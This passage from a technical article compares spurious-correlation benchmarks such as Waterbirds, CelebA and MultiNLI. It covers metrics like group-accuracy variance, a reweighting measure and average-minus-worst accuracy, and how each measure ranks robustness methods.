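Bell and colleagues use the spread of group accuracies to decide whether a benchmark is fit for comparing methods. They train a model by ordinary empirical risk minimization (ERM) and calculate the standard deviation of its group accuracies. If the model is already about equally accurate on every group, there is no real worst group to improve. They also calculate the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across 22 training methods, because a benchmark on which all methods score alike can't rank them.

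Their third check needs a measure of how much the spurious correlation contributes to the difficulty of the task. They train the same network twice, once by ERM and once with more weight on small groups, and compare how well the two models predict the labels in the worst test group:

$$D=\log\frac{P(\text{worst-group labels}\mid\text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{worst-group labels}\mid\text{ERM model})}.$$

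(Bell and colleagues call this quantity $K$, but here $K$ is the number of groups.) A high $D$ means that reweighting helps a lot, as it should if the spurious correlation is the main difficulty. Benchmarks with similar values of $D$ should then rank methods similarly, and their paper tests whether they do.

| Benchmark | Standard deviation of ERM's group accuracies (points) | Standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods (points) | $D$ |
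|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetBG (objects and backgrounds) | 0.65 | 2.16 | −0.01 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 6.47 | 2.96 | 0.22 |
| MetaShift (indoor and outdoor version) | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.18 |
| MultiNLI | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.15 |
| Waterbirds | 12.65 | 5.31 | 1.32 |
| Citybirds (Waterbirds with urban and rural scenes) | 15.57 | 11.01 | 1.32 |
| CivilComments | 19.40 | 8.06 | 1.00 |
| CelebA | 23.61 | 13.90 | 2.39 |
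| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 31.52 | 22.94 | 1.35 |
| CMNIST (coloured digits) | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.80 |

ImageNetBG fails every check. Its standard deviation of 0.65 points corresponds to a variance of about 0.4 squared points, compared with 160 for Waterbirds and 557 for CelebA. A method's rank on ImageNetBG therefore gives almost no information about how the method handles spurious correlations.

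Across these ten benchmarks, the correlation between the first two columns is 0.93. The methods differ more in worst-group accuracy on benchmarks where ERM's accuracy differs more between groups. Bell and colleagues report the same relationship. They found no benchmark with large differences between groups but similar scores for all methods, though they think one could exist. Some of the relationship is expected, because ERM is one of the methods compared and its low worst-group accuracy leaves the others more room to improve.

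A large spread in group accuracy doesn't establish that a benchmark tests spurious correlations. Bell and colleagues built Animals vs. Plants as a check on their own procedure. Its groups combine the class with the continent, Asia or Europe. A simple classifier trained on the features of an existing network could not identify the continent better than chance, so there was no usable shortcut, yet ERM's group accuracies had a standard deviation of 6.47 points. MultiNLI, with 10.81, and NICO++, an image dataset with 11.14, are close to Waterbirds on this measure, but their $D$ values are −0.15 and −0.47, compared with 1.32 for Waterbirds. Something other than the spurious correlation must make some of their groups hard.

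Variance has the same weakness when it is used to measure a single model. The test works better for rejecting a benchmark than for approving one. Bell and colleagues set no threshold for a standard deviation that is too low, and they warn that outliers can influence it. Benchmarks with different numbers of groups also aren't strictly comparable.

Group DRO had the highest worst-group accuracy averaged over all the benchmarks, but when Bell and colleagues removed the benchmarks that failed their checks, the highest was ReSample, which draws training examples equally often from each group. They then compared the two methods on nine datasets. ReSample did better on six, but the mean difference was only 0.7 points, so the choice had little practical effect in this case. In five of eight cases, the method that won on the single benchmark with the most similar $D$ did better than the overall winner.

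Bell and colleagues also object to CelebA for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Outside annotators assigned each celebrity one of two genders, and the benchmark links that label to hair colour. Bell and colleagues consider this potentially harmful to non-binary and gender-nonconforming people, and say researchers should stop using CelebA for benchmarking.

### Differences between two accuracies

Many papers report a difference between two accuracies instead of the variance that Liu and colleagues report. *Spuriousness-Aware Meta-Learning for Learning Robust Classifiers*, for example, reports average minus worst-group accuracy alongside worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds-95%, this difference ranks the eleven methods almost exactly as variance does, with a rank correlation of 0.96. SupER is again first, with a difference of 2.9 points, and JTT is second, with 3.1. Like variance, the difference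 in practice measures spread and tends to favour methods with low averages.

Le and colleagues collected results for Waterbirds that give a clear example of how methods rank under each measure. PRUSC, their own method, and DCWP both extract a smaller network from a trained one, and DCWP uses the images that an ERM model got wrong. SPARE infers groups from a network's outputs early in training and then samples them evenly. The last column is calculated from the other two.

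| Method | Average (%) | Worst group (%) | Average minus worst (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARE | 96.2 | 91.6 | 4.6 |
| DFR | 93.7 | 91.5 | 2.2 |
| CnC | 92.0 | 89.9 | 2.1 |
| Group DRO | 90.3 | 87.0 | 3.3 |
| PRUSC | 89.4 | 82.5 | 6.9 |
| ERM | 91.5 | 74.9 | 16.6 |
| DCWP | 82.2 | 66.4 | 15.8 |

DCWP has a smaller difference between average and worst-group accuracy than ERM, although it is 9.3 points less accurate on average and 8.5 points less accurate on the worst group. SPARE has the highest average and worst-group accuracy but a larger difference than DFR, CnC or Group DRO. Some of that may be due to how average accuracy was defined. Le and colleagues took the SPARE and CnC figures from the original papers, and an average weighted by training shares would be higher than one over all test images for the same model. Worst-group accuracy doesn't have this problem because it involves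 no weights.

Le and colleagues judge whether groups receive equal treatment with a different measure, the "unbiased accuracy gap". It is accuracy on the official test set minus accuracy on a balanced test set, in which the attribute and the label are unrelated. The measure suits CelebA because the official test set has 9,767 women without blond hair and only 180 blond men, so a model that fails on blond men loses little accuracy on that set and much more on the balanced one.

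On other benchmarks, the same gap can completely fail to detect a shortcut. In the Waterbirds test set, background and label are already unrelated, so a classifier that uses only the background is right on half of both the official and balanced sets and has a gap of zero. With four equal groups in the balanced set, the Waterbirds gap is $0.28L$ regardless of the difference between aligned and conflicting groups, where $L$ is the difference in mean accuracy between the landbird and waterbird groups. On SpuCo Dogs, where the official test groups are equally large, the gap would be zero for every model. Interpreting this gap therefore requires knowing the group proportions in the official test set.

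The CelebA test set has only 180 blond men, which also makes rankings by worst-group accuracy less reliable. Six methods that Le and colleagues list have worst-group accuracies between 88.3% and 90.3%. If blond men are the worst group, each figure has a standard error of about 2.3 points from the sampling of test images alone. The order of the six could easily change with another test set, whichever measure the paper used to rank them.
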